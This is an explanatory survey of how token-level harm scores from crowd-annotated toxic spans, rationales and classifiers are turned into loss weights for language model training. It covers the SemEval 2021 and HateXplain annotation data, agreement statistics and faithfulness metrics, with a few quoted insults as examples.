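# Span-level harm detectors and token attribution as sources of per-token training scores

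## What a per-token training score is and where it comes from

A per-token training score is a number that belongs to one token of a text and helps to set how much a language model learns from that token. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that the model reads and predicts. Developers use these scores because one document can contain both useful and harmful text. A forum post about tomatoes may end in an insult, and a developer who throws out the post also loses the harmless part. With a score for every token, the developer can keep the post and hold back, or even reverse, the learning on the insult alone. The scorer, which produces the scores, can be a person, a classifier or another language model, and its mistakes carry over into training.

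### Weights in the training loss

Language models learn by guessing the next token. For a text x₁, x₂, … the model assigns each token a probability given everything before it, and training adjusts the model to make this sum small:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Each term is one token's loss. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. All tokens count alike, the insult as much as the tomatoes. The weighted form puts a factor wₜ, the token weight, in front of each term:

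L = −Σₜ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A weight of 1 leaves a token's term in the loss unchanged, 0 removes it, and anything in between reduces it. Some trainers also divide the weighted sum by the total of the weights, so masking some tokens slightly increases the influence of all the others. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) does this for a model that handles messages about altitudes, headings and runways. Its weights mostly emphasize the important fields, with 2.0 for a judgment of the risk level and 0.5 for the explanatory text.

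A per-token loss weight controls only one of a token's two roles in training. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, point out that every token is first a target, which the model learns to predict, and then context for predicting what follows. They replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with wrong ones, in one role at a time. Compared with random tokens, wrong tokens that fitted the preceding text did less damage as targets and more as context. Removing the loss at exactly the corrupted positions did not reduce the damage from these plausible replacements, but flagging the same positions in the input recovered about 40% of it. The replacements were wrong rather than harmful, so the numbers may not carry over to toxic text, but a toxic token with weight zero still affects the predictions that come after it.

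### From score to weight

The simplest way to turn scores into weights is a threshold. If sₜ is the score of token t and a higher score means more harm, the trainer picks a cut-off τ and sets wₜ = 0 where sₜ ≥ τ and wₜ = 1 elsewhere. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold to a related problem, keeping private data such as passwords out of a model. They slide a window of, say, four tokens along the text and compute the average loss of each window under a public language model. They then mask every token that lies in at least one window whose average is at or above the threshold. A stricter variant masks a token only if several such windows contain it.

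Hard selection by a threshold discards the difference between a score just over the line and one far beyond it, while soft weighting keeps it. *GAW-PO* (2026), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, scales the penalty on each token of the rejected answer by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight decreases as the token's score rises, because a high score means that suppressing the token would also damage the chosen answer. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), on making a trained model forget particular text, pairs both hard selection and soft weighting with four different losses. Soft weighting needs scores whose size is meaningful, whereas a threshold only needs them to be in the right order.

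Choosing τ requires judging which mistake is worse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered tokens to keep medical knowledge out of small models. By default, they chose the threshold with the best F1 (a measure of accuracy, defined below) on held-out text. They also tried thresholds that filtered from 3% to 50% of all tokens.

Trainers then use the result in one of three ways.

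Loss masking sets a token's weight to zero but leaves the token visible as context. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use it in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. To predict the harmless words after an insult, a model has to make some sense of the insult, but training never rewards it for producing one. In their tests on toxic Reddit posts, models trained with masking recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same posts, and wrote less of it. Rathi and Radford also tried removal, which replaces the token with a placeholder. The model then can't learn from the token as context, and the surrounding text loses some coherence.

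Unlikelihood loss lowers a token's probability p by replacing the usual loss term, −log p, with −log(1 − p). The new term is 0.01 when p is 0.01 and 2.3 when p is 0.9, so it pushes hardest against the tokens the model is most likely to produce. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to stop models repeating themselves, by penalizing words that had already appeared in the context. Giving the token a weight of −1 in the ordinary loss would also lower its probability, but log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so training could keep lowering the loss indefinitely, whereas the unlikelihood term levels off at zero. False alarms do more harm with unlikelihood loss than with masking, so Wang and colleagues applied it only to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99, while they masked everything above 0.0001.

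Per-token rewards come from reinforcement learning, where the model writes text and a reward model grades it. The standard method gives the whole answer one grade, attached to its last token. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead attaches a grade to the last token of each sentence or part-sentence, and the learning algorithm spreads the credit back over the earlier tokens. The test used prompts that tend to elicit toxic text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The highest toxicity score among four samples per prompt, averaged across prompts, was 0.192 before reinforcement learning, 0.130 after training with one grade per answer, and 0.081 after training with sentence-level grades.

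### Why one score for the document is not enough

Imagine a comment of 1,000 characters, roughly 200 tokens, that gives sound advice on when to prune tomato plants, except for one sentence near the end, "You're just silly." *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) quotes that sentence from a public collection of toxic comments, in which crowd workers marked only "silly" as toxic. Suppose a document classifier, a model that gives one harm score to a whole text, rates the comment at 0.3.

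A single score of 0.3 for the whole comment doesn't show which tokens are harmful. Every token gets the same 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 masks nothing and a threshold of 0.2 masks all 200 tokens to catch one. Soft weights have the same problem. At a weight of 0.7, the model still learns most of the insult and loses some of the gardening text. A comment that is unfriendly throughout but contains no rude words could also score 0.3, and no formula applied to the score afterwards can tell the two comments apart.

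Sentence scores reduce the problem but don't remove it. Wang and colleagues assigned each token the score of its sentence, which here would give "You're just" the same weight as "silly". Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering on models of 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in the neighbouring subject of biology less.

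### Measuring whether the scores are right

Researchers check a scorer against a gold span, the run of characters accepted as correct after combining several annotators' marks. Precision is the share of the flagged text that falls inside the gold span, and recall is the share of the gold span that the scorer flagged. In "You're just silly." the gold span is "silly", which has five characters. A scorer that flags "just silly" marks ten characters, five of them correct, so its precision is 5/10 = 0.5 and its recall is 5/5 = 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), or 0.67 here. *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes the usual character-level version, which computes F1 for each post and then averages over posts.

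Harmful tokens are rare, which lowers a scorer's precision. If 1% of characters are harmful, a scorer that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has a precision of only about 15%, because it flags more than five times as many harmless characters as harmful ones. Tyagi and colleagues had this problem when they searched code for leaked credentials. Their scores ranked credential characters above ordinary ones very well (0.900 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the character-level F1 was only 0.471 because any single threshold masked too much ordinary code.

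The gold span is itself a product of human judgment, so it matters whether the humans agree. Raw agreement flatters them. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a text of some 19,000 tokens in which about 200 belong to the phenomenon of interest. Two annotators who each picked a completely different 200 would still agree on 98% of the tokens. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

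Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator marked at random at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Artstein's two annotators have a kappa very slightly below zero.

If one annotator marks "silly" in the tomato comment and another marks "just silly", they differ on five of its 1,000 characters, so Aₒ is 0.995. Chance agreement is 0.005 × 0.01 + 0.995 × 0.99, or about 0.985, and kappa is 0.66. If the text were only the 18-character sentence, the same two marks would give a kappa of 0.47. The annotators still disagree on the same five characters, but chance agreement is lower because there is less unmarked text around them. Kappas from a collection of long posts and a collection of short posts are therefore not directly comparable.

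Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates chance from all annotators' labels pooled together, works with any number of annotators and with missing marks, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For two annotators and a yes-or-no label it hardly differs from kappa, and on the tomato comment both are 0.66. Artstein reports that computational linguists generally accept values above 0.8 as reliable, with some tolerance for lower values. Annotators can agree and still be wrong because, as Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, two observers may share the same prejudice.

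### From characters to tokens

People mark characters but models train on tokens, so someone has to convert the character labels into token labels. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021), a shared competition on finding toxic spans, defined the task in terms of words but published the gold spans as character positions counted from zero. In "You're just silly." the gold span runs from 12 to 16. Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so " silly" becomes one token that runs from 11 to 16, and the gold span begins inside it.

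The trainer needs a rule for tokens that lie only partly inside a span. If a token counts as harmful only when it lies wholly inside, the insult is missed because its token includes a space outside the span. If any overlap is enough, the insult is caught. Rathi and Radford chose this rule when they moved labels from one tokenizer to another, so a partly harmful token became harmful as a whole. But if an annotator selects one space too many, this rule also marks the next word's token as harmful, and a harmless word loses its weight.

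*HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports that about 90% of the competition's spans match word boundaries. The rest include spans that begin or end on a space, contain a single stray character, or miss a word's first letter. The team trimmed the spaces, dropped the single characters, and extended the remaining spans left to the start of the word. They also tried discarding words that annotators had only partly marked, but this performed worse. Converting token scores back to characters can also introduce errors. If a scorer correctly flags only the token " silly", its character-level precision is 5/6 unless the leading space is stripped first, because the space counts as a false positive.

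### Three questions behind a score

Two scorers can disagree about a word without either being wrong, because they may measure different things.

A per-token score may measure whether the token itself is harmful in context. "Silly" is an insult in "You're just silly" and harmless in "my silly cat", so the scorer needs the surrounding text, but it doesn't need to judge whether the rest of the document is harmful.

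A per-token score may instead indicate whether the token caused the document's label, which can differ from whether the token is harmful. Pavlopoulos and colleagues observe that a post may be toxic without containing any toxic span, and that a post that is not toxic may contain words that count as toxic spans elsewhere. Sarcasm can produce the first case, and quotation often produces the second. When the label comes from a classifier, the cause may also be a token that no reader would call harmful. For example, a classifier might rely on "You're" because insults so often address someone.

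A per-token score can also measure whether the token made the text so far worse. Wu and colleagues do this for toxicity, one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they run Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on everything written up to that point, and the sentence's reward is the score before it minus the score after it. Suppose the tomato comment scores 0.02 before the rude sentence, 0.30 after it and 0.22 after a friendly sign-off. The rude sentence gets −0.28 and the sign-off gets +0.08, although the sign-off only diluted the toxicity already there. The rewards always add up to the starting score minus the final one, so the method divides a document score among sentences according to their order, and the insult's share might change if it came first.

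These questions are all about the text, but training depends on what the model becomes after learning from the token. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap. Their classifier finds tokens relevant to medicine as a stand-in for tokens that help make a model good at it, and some of those influential tokens may contain no medical knowledge. *GAW-PO* comes closer to measuring influence because its score compares the changes that different tokens would make to the model's parameters.

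Per-token training scores come from six kinds of scorer. Human annotators highlight the words they find harmful or the words they think explain a label (a rationale), so their marks show either harm in itself or cause, depending on the instructions. Tagging models learn from these marks to give each token of new text a probability of being harmful, and what that probability measures depends on what the annotators were told to mark. Attribution methods divide a document classifier's output among the input tokens, so they measure what caused the classifier's verdict. Comparisons of language models score a token by how much likelier it is under a model of toxic text than under a model of ordinary text, given the words before it, which comes closest to measuring harm in itself. Token-level reward models learn from people's preferences or corrections to grade each token as the text unfolds, usually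 by whether it made things worse. Prompted large language models mark harmful spans according to written instructions, and can judge harm in itself, cause, or whether a token made things worse if the prompt is clear about which is meant.

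## Toxic spans marked by crowd workers: the SemEval 2021 data

Researchers train or test most other scorers on human marks, so errors in the marks affect many scorers. SemEval 2021, part of a yearly series of language-processing competitions, produced the first public collection of toxic spans in English. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had crowd workers highlight the toxic words in 10,629 online comments, and 91 teams entered systems to reproduce the highlights.

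### From comments to gold spans

The comments come from Civil Comments, a start-up whose software ran the comment sections of about 50 English-language news sites. When it closed in 2017, its founders and researchers at Google Jigsaw published more than two million comments, and crowd workers rated each one as a whole. For about 30,000 comments, a majority of at least three raters called the comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people want to leave the conversation.

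Pavlopoulos and colleagues took all their posts from these 30,000, so the collection contains no posts that the first raters found harmless. A scorer could do well on it and still flag far too much in ordinary text. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) had to add non-toxic comments from the same archive to test scorers on both kinds of post in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*.

Workers were told that earlier raters had judged the comment toxic, and were asked "what parts of the comments are responsible for this". They highlighted each toxic run of words, decided for themselves how much to include, and labeled it as an insult, a threat, an identity-based attack, an obscenity or some other toxicity. The labels were mostly meant to make workers think about the words, and the organizers later merged the five types. Workers could tick one box if they did not find the comment toxic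 and another if it was toxic as a whole, and were supposed to highlight nothing if they ticked either.

The organizers then counted votes character by character. They planned for seven workers per post, but the actual number ranged from three to seven in the test set and from two to seven elsewhere. A character counts as toxic if a majority of the post's raters included it in a highlight, and a gold span is an unbroken run of such characters. One of the test posts reads "Youre an idiot." Suppose five workers rated it, three highlighting "idiot" and two highlighting "an idiot". Each letter of "idiot" has five votes and each letter of "an" has two, so the gold span is "idiot", at positions 9 to 13.

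The competition data has 690 trial posts, 7,939 training posts and 2,000 test posts. Posts average about 200 characters, and gold spans average 13.1 characters in the training set and 7.9 in the test set. About two thirds of the training spans are single words. "Stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times, while phrases such as "mentally ill" are less common. A few spans are very long. One team's report, *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), gives an average span length of 2.29 words and a maximum of 176 for the trial and training posts. Schouten and colleagues calculate that gold spans cover 13.2% of the average post, so a trainer who masked exactly those characters would still train on about 87% of a toxic comment.

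### The official metric

The organizers ranked systems by character-level F1, averaged over posts. Recall is undefined for a post with no gold span, so they scored such a post 1 if the system also marked nothing and 0 otherwise.

In "Youre an idiot." the gold span is "idiot", which has five characters. A system that marks "an idiot" marks eight characters, so its precision is 5/8, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.625 / 1.625, or about 0.77. A system that marks only "idiot" scores 1, and one that marks nothing scores 0.

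F1 also penalizes errors that would hardly matter in training. Many competing systems skipped small words inside longer insults. If the gold span is "piece of crap" and a system marks only "piece" and "crap", it finds nine of 13 characters and scores 0.82, although the missing "of" is harmless by itself.

On a post without a gold span, a system scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one character. Such posts make up 19.7% of the test set, so a program that never marked anything would score 19.7 out of 100. The organizers' random baseline, which marked each character with a probability of one half, scored only 12.22. A system that marks something in every post can score at most 80.3, and the winning entry scored 70.83. Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu (2021) report in *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* that their model marked something in 295 test posts without a gold span, and so lost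 almost 15 points.

### How far the raters agreed

To measure agreement, Pavlopoulos and colleagues treated every character as a separate yes-or-no decision. They computed Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on a post, averaged over the pairs, and then averaged over the posts. The average kappa was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 posts and always above 0.55 on larger samples of up to 1,000 posts.

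If one rater marks "idiot" in "Youre an idiot." and another marks "an idiot", they agree on 12 of the 15 characters. Chance agreement is 0.49, so their kappa is 0.61. If the second rater instead ticks the "not toxic" box and marks nothing, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 10/15, so kappa is 0, as it would be for a post of any length. Raters who disagree about whether a comment is toxic therefore lower the average kappa much more than raters who disagree about where the insult begins.

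In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (2022), Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues had five workers mark toxic spans in each of 87 randomly chosen posts. Earlier raters had found all 87 posts toxic, but all five new workers found only 31 toxic, and a majority found 51 toxic. Agreement on the spans was higher when more workers found the post toxic. Average kappa was 0.65 on the 31 posts, 0.55 on the 51 and 0.48 on all 87, which implies an average a little under 0.4 on the 56 posts that at least one worker did not find toxic.

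The researchers consider the agreement reasonable for posts that raters agree are toxic, and note that it is slightly higher than in earlier studies in which people only had to label whole posts. That is a fair defence of the workers, but 0.65 is still well below the 0.8 that computational linguists usually want. It also comes from posts chosen because the raters agreed about them, whereas someone scoring the tokens of a new corpus has to deal with disputed posts too.

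Agreement can be much lower than in the SemEval data. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues had data science students, usually five per comment, annotate 1,983 Wikipedia comments for *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (2025). Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57 for whether a comment was offensive but 0.05, barely above chance, for which words were vulgar. The definition of vulgar covered any language unfit for civilized discussion, and this breadth may explain part of the difference from the SemEval figures. The researchers also examined 50 spans that three students had marked and two had not. Ten were plainly vulgar and six plainly weren't, so about a third of these split votes look like mistakes. Most of the others depended on the reader's standards or on the context, and more careful annotators might have split over them too.

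### Two releases that do not match

The 2022 paper presents the ToxicSpans dataset, whose posts come from the same 30,000 toxic comments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues mention that the competition used part of this dataset, but the statistics for the two differ greatly. In the table, the shares of competition posts without a gold span come from Schouten and colleagues' count, and the other figures come from the dataset's creators.

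| | SemEval trial | SemEval training | SemEval test | ToxicSpans (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 690 | 7,939 | 2,000 | 11,035 |
| Raters per post | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 | 3 to 7 | 3 |
| Posts with no gold span | 6.2% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 48.7% |
| Mean gold spans per post | 1.43 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Mean length of a gold span, in characters | 10.8 | 13.1 | 7.9 | 7.0 |

Most of the drop in spans per post comes from posts with no gold spans. Among posts with at least one, the average is about 1.1 in both ToxicSpans and the competition's test set, and about 1.5 in the training set.

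The number of raters per post is uncertain. The 2022 paper gives three, but its account of the costs lists 59,486 judgements for 11,035 posts, which is more than five each. The two descriptions of the task also differ. Under the 2021 instructions, workers had to mark the words responsible for the toxic label. According to the 2022 paper, they highlighted anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough to make someone want to leave, which depends on whether the words are harmful in themselves.

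Neither paper explains the gap in gold spans, but the post counts give a rough estimate of its size. About 920 posts in the competition data have no gold span. If all 10,629 competition posts are among the 11,035 in ToxicSpans and kept their labels, ToxicSpans could have at most about 1,330 posts without a gold span, even if every additional post had none. It has about 5,000. So if ToxicSpans does include all the competition posts, several thousand of them have a gold span in the competition data and none in ToxicSpans.

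The competition's training and test sets also differ in the share of posts without a gold span, which is three times as high in the test set. Paraschiv and colleagues found that the toxicity scores given to whole comments, before anyone highlighted words, averaged 0.843 for training posts and 0.844 for test posts, so milder test posts don't explain the difference.

If a trainer masked the gold spans, about one toxic comment in 16 would have nothing masked under the competition's training labels, compared with about one in two under the 2022 labels.

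### Errors in the marks

The labels are also inconsistent across comments. Satława, Zamłyńska and colleagues (2021), in *SRPOL DIALOGUE SYSTEMS at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, found "stupidity" unmarked in one comment, marked alone in another and marked with its modifiers elsewhere. In "He is such an ass" the gold span covers the whole sentence, but in "What an arrogant arse!" it covers only "arse". *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes a post in which the team's models marked "ignorant" but the gold spans didn't include it. The team wasn't sure which was right, and concluded that this task isn't easy for crowd workers.

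Satława and colleagues then had 14 linguists mark the trial and test posts again under the organizers' instructions, with three linguists marking each comment. The linguists marked more single words than the crowd workers had, and sometimes whole sentences or comments. The team believes the new marks are more consistent but gives no agreement figure, so it's hard to tell whether the linguists were more reliable or just stricter.

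Two groups have estimated how often a scorer's apparent error is due to a faulty gold span. *You Only Prompt Once* (2023) examined 100 posts where its model disagreed with the gold spans, and attributed 47 of the disagreements to the labels. In 17 of the 47, the gold span covered only part of the toxic text, as in a comment with "stupid" marked and "idiots" not. In 15 there was no gold span, although the model had found toxic words. Nine gold spans mixed harmless words with toxic ones, and six contained only harmless words. Schouten and colleagues did a similar check on the errors of three kinds of scorer and judged the label doubtful in 23.5% of the SemEval cases. Both groups were reviewing their own systems' errors, which gave them some reason to blame the labels. Both percentages apply only to posts where the scorer and gold span disagreed, so the share of faulty labels in the whole dataset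 could be much lower.

*HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5* reports an F1 of 69.68 on the trial posts with the clean-up of spaces, stray characters and cut-off words described in the previous section, and 66.44 without it. This gain is about as large as the gap between the winning and median teams on the test set. But the clean-up only fixes the edges of spans, and a program can't decide in the same way whether "ignorant" is an insult. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which re-annotated ToxicSpans and four other datasets, describes some noise as inevitable because toxicity is subjective.

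### What an empty gold span can mean

The test post "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." has no gold span, although it contains an obvious insult. The published data don't show why, but the voting rule can easily produce this result. Suppose one of three raters highlights "despicable", another highlights "trash", and the third ticks the box for a comment that is toxic as a whole. All three found the comment toxic, but no character has more than one vote, so the gold span is empty. It would also be empty if all three had ticked "not toxic", because ticking either box adds no votes for any character. The ToxicSpans release records which box each rater ticked, so its users can separate these cases.

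Sometimes the raters may be right that no particular words make a comment toxic. The 2022 paper's example is "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture." Every word is ordinary, and the hostility comes from what the sentence claims about a group of people. Sarcasm often works the same way. Pavlopoulos and colleagues point out that even a person might be unable to make such a comment polite without changing it beyond recognition.

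Their paper contains some evidence on how common such comments are. They ran their best tagging model over 2,778 toxic comments from another dataset, and it found no toxic span in about half of them. A separate classifier, which scores whole comments, gave that half an average toxicity of 0.80, against 0.94 for the comments with a span. The tagger isn't very reliable, though. In a test on 1,001 ToxicSpans posts, it marked nothing in 217 that had gold spans, so it probably missed plain insults in some of the 2,778 comments too.

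Some comments are toxic as a whole, with no specific toxic span, and better annotation can't solve the problem this creates for training. If every token gets a harm score of zero, the model learns the entire hostile message, but giving every token a high score amounts to discarding the comment, which loses the advantage of scoring tokens individually.

### What the majority vote discards

In 2022 the researchers computed the fraction of raters who had marked each character, then kept the characters above 50%. With three raters the fraction can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the cut changes 1/3 to 0 and 2/3 to 1.

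A trainer could set each token's weight to one minus its harm score. With the fractions as scores, a token that one rater in three marked gets a weight of 0.67, and a token that two marked gets 0.33. With the gold spans as scores, the weights are 1 and 0, so one crowd worker's vote decides whether the model trains on the token at full weight or not at all. Weights based on the fractions change more gradually and keep some of the uncertainty shown by the kappa values.

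Voting on each character separately can also produce an annotation that no rater made. If one rater highlights "despicable", another "despicable piece of trash" and a third "trash", the gold annotation marks "despicable" and "trash" but not the words between them.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues warn that a majority vote can also erase minority views, and that members of minorities may be a minority among the annotators too. Their workers came most often from Venezuela and the United States. If only one rater in three recognizes a phrase as a slur against some group, the gold span omits it, and a scorer trained on these labels learns to treat it as harmless. Pavlopoulos and colleagues therefore released every rater's highlights under pseudonymous identifiers, so that others can combine the votes differently. They also trained one of their tagging models on the fractions, because that had worked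 best in preliminary experiments.

Fractions from three raters are still crude, and a score of 1/3 could reflect either a careless click or a considered opinion. Pachinger and colleagues found that five annotations per comment were enough to separate the two fairly well. But highlighting spans already costs about three times as much as labelling whole posts, and ToxicSpans cost $21,089.

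## Rationales that annotators give for hate speech labels

The SemEval workers marked the words that made a comment toxic. Annotators for the widely used *HateXplain* dataset (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) marked the words that justified calling a post hateful or offensive, which are often different words. *HateXplain* contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a social network with little moderation, collected by searching for terms from existing lists of hateful and abusive words. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and picked the groups it targeted, such as women, Muslims or refugees. The majority vote gave 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. The three workers each chose a different label for the other 919 posts.

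If the majority had called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words or phrases that could justify the label. Mathew and colleagues tried to use workers who had labelled the post but couldn't always do so, so some rationales explain someone else's decision. Workers highlighted an average of about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post has 23.4 tokens. Highlights in the SemEval data are mostly single words.

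### Why the marks include the targeted group

Annotators who are asked to justify a label may mark words that are harmless by themselves. Hate speech usually means an attack on people for belonging to some group, so the name of the group is part of the reason for the label. One of the dataset's examples is "I hate arabs". It is hate speech only because it contains both "hate" and "arabs", so an annotator has good reason to mark both. SemEval annotators, who were asked for the parts responsible for a comment's toxicity, could reason the same way, but a comment can be toxic without mentioning any group, and "idiot" is usually enough to justify the label.

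The three content words that annotators marked most often in the hateful posts are two slurs and "moslems". In the offensive posts, "white" is among the top three.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen et al., 2026) reproduces a post that calls supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic culture "idiot liberal progressives" and globalists. All three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", and two marked "illegal" and "liberal". Only one marked "idiot", and that annotator had labelled the post offensive, while the other two had labelled it hate speech. A majority vote therefore drops the post's only plain insult. If a trainer masked the loss on the words the majority marked, the language model would still be trained to predict "idiot" in this post, but not "islamic".

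### A word list that does not carry over

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested how well HateXplain's highlights transfer to ToxicSpans. They listed every token that occurred inside a HateXplain highlight, then marked those tokens wherever they appeared in ToxicSpans posts. This list scored an F1 of 10.6. A list made the same way from ToxicSpans' own training spans scored 41.0, and random marking scored 7.3.

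The HateXplain list mostly failed by marking too much, with a precision of 7.1 against 39.1 for the other list. Long rationales make that likely, because they contain group names, and a single highlighted phrase with "are" in it is enough to put "are" on the list. The researchers' explanation is that hate speech is only one kind of toxicity. But a list that was merely too narrow would miss a lot of toxic text, and the HateXplain list's recall was 43.7, not far below the other list's 48.7.

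Schouten and colleagues built stricter lists, which kept a word only if a large enough share of its occurrences fell inside marked spans. Their HateXplain list scored 13.6 on toxic SemEval posts, against 59.8 for a list built from SemEval's own training data. This time recall was the bigger problem, at 9.1, so the difference in vocabulary between the datasets matters too. A ready-made lexicon of abusive words scored 46.1 on the same posts, which suggests that the HateXplain list's low score comes more from the HateXplain marks than from the use of a word list.

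Group names may explain less of the failure than the examples suggest. Tagging models also lose much of their accuracy when moved between the two datasets, but Schouten and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the errors of a tagger trained on HateXplain and tested on SemEval involved wrongly marking a target group. The datasets also differ in platform, labels and instructions, so neither test can isolate the effect of asking for a justification. The tests do show that a trainer can't use HateXplain's marked words as a general list of harmful ones, because masking the words on that list would also mask ordinary mentions of ethnic and religious groups throughout a corpus.

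### How far the annotators agree

Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for HateXplain's labels and 0.49 for its rationales, both far below the usual threshold of 0.8. Mathew and colleagues measured overlap, the number of tokens two annotators both marked divided by the number at least one marked. The average was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for random marks of five tokens each. Two random picks of five tokens from a post of average length should overlap by only about 0.13, so the 0.36 is surprisingly high and the comparison is hard to interpret.

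Annotators can disagree about a post's label while highlighting similar words. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that annotators disagreed about the label in 48.7% of HateXplain's training posts. Among posts where every annotator chose either hate speech or offensive, but they did not all choose the same label, the average overlap between two annotators' highlighted tokens was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label. The difference was not significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same tokens and still chose different labels. The researchers conclude that these annotators saw the same evidence but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places.

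This helps a little if a trainer wants to mask harmful words whatever their category. But the finding covers only 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set. In the other 545, at least one annotator had called the post normal and so had nothing to highlight. Some highlights also look careless. *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that a prompted language model reproduced many of the human rationales, and that annotators had sometimes marked words with little relevance, such as "prominently".

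### Training a classifier to attend to the marked words

Mathew and colleagues trained classifiers on the rationales as well as the labels. They used BERT, a language model from Google, and an older recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. Both models compute attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the representation from which the model predicts the label. They wanted the training to shift these weights towards the words that annotators had marked.

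Each token first gets a value mᵢ, the fraction of annotators who highlighted it, much like the characters in ToxicSpans. In the immigration post, "islamic" gets 1, "liberal" 2/3, "idiot" 1/3 and "are" 0. A softmax then turns these values into a target distribution that adds up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(mᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the target concentrates on the marked tokens. If each of the post's 16 words is one token, a τ of 1 gives a target of 0.105 to "islamic", which every annotator marked, and 0.039 to "are", which none did. A τ of 0.2 widens the gap, giving 0.221 to "islamic", 0.008 to "idiot" and 0.001 to "are". Mathew and colleagues tuned τ on held-out data. For normal posts, they gave every token the same target, 1 divided by the length of the post.

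The training loss then has two terms:

L = L_label + λ L_att, where L_att = −Σᵢ gᵢ log aᵢ

L_label is the usual classification loss and aᵢ is the model's attention to token i. L_att is smallest when the attention matches the target. Mathew and colleagues tried each power of ten from 0.001 to 100 for λ and chose 100 for both models, based on classification performance rather than the quality of the explanations. Since 100 was the largest value they tried, a larger one might have worked better.

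### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation of a classifier's decision is plausible if it convinces people, which researchers usually measure by its overlap with human rationales. It is faithful if it reflects what the classifier used to make the decision. An explanation that highlights "idiot" is plausible, but it isn't faithful if the classifier relied on "islamic" instead.

Two tests of faithfulness remove tokens and measure how the prediction changes. Let p(x) be the probability the model assigns to its chosen label for the whole post, and let r be the tokens the explanation selects, here the five with the highest scores.

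Comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

Sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of being hate speech, and an explanation attributes this to five tokens. If removing those tokens lowers the probability to 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.5, so the tokens mattered to the prediction. If the five tokens alone give a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, so they were nearly enough by themselves. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency indicate a faithful explanation.

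The table gives Mathew and colleagues' results using attention weights as the explanation. The bias score measures how well a model ranks toxic posts above normal ones among posts that mention a particular group. It combines the results for ten groups so that the worst count most. Plausibility is the F1 between the model's top tokens and the human rationale.

| Model and training data | Accuracy | Bias score (higher is better) | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
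|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, labels only | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network, labels and rationales | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, labels and rationales | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Bias decreased on this measure. On another, which tests whether a model confuses normal posts about a group with toxic posts about something else, the recurrent network's score fell from 0.662 to 0.636. The rationales made the recurrent network's attention more plausible and BERT's less plausible, and sufficiency worsened for both.

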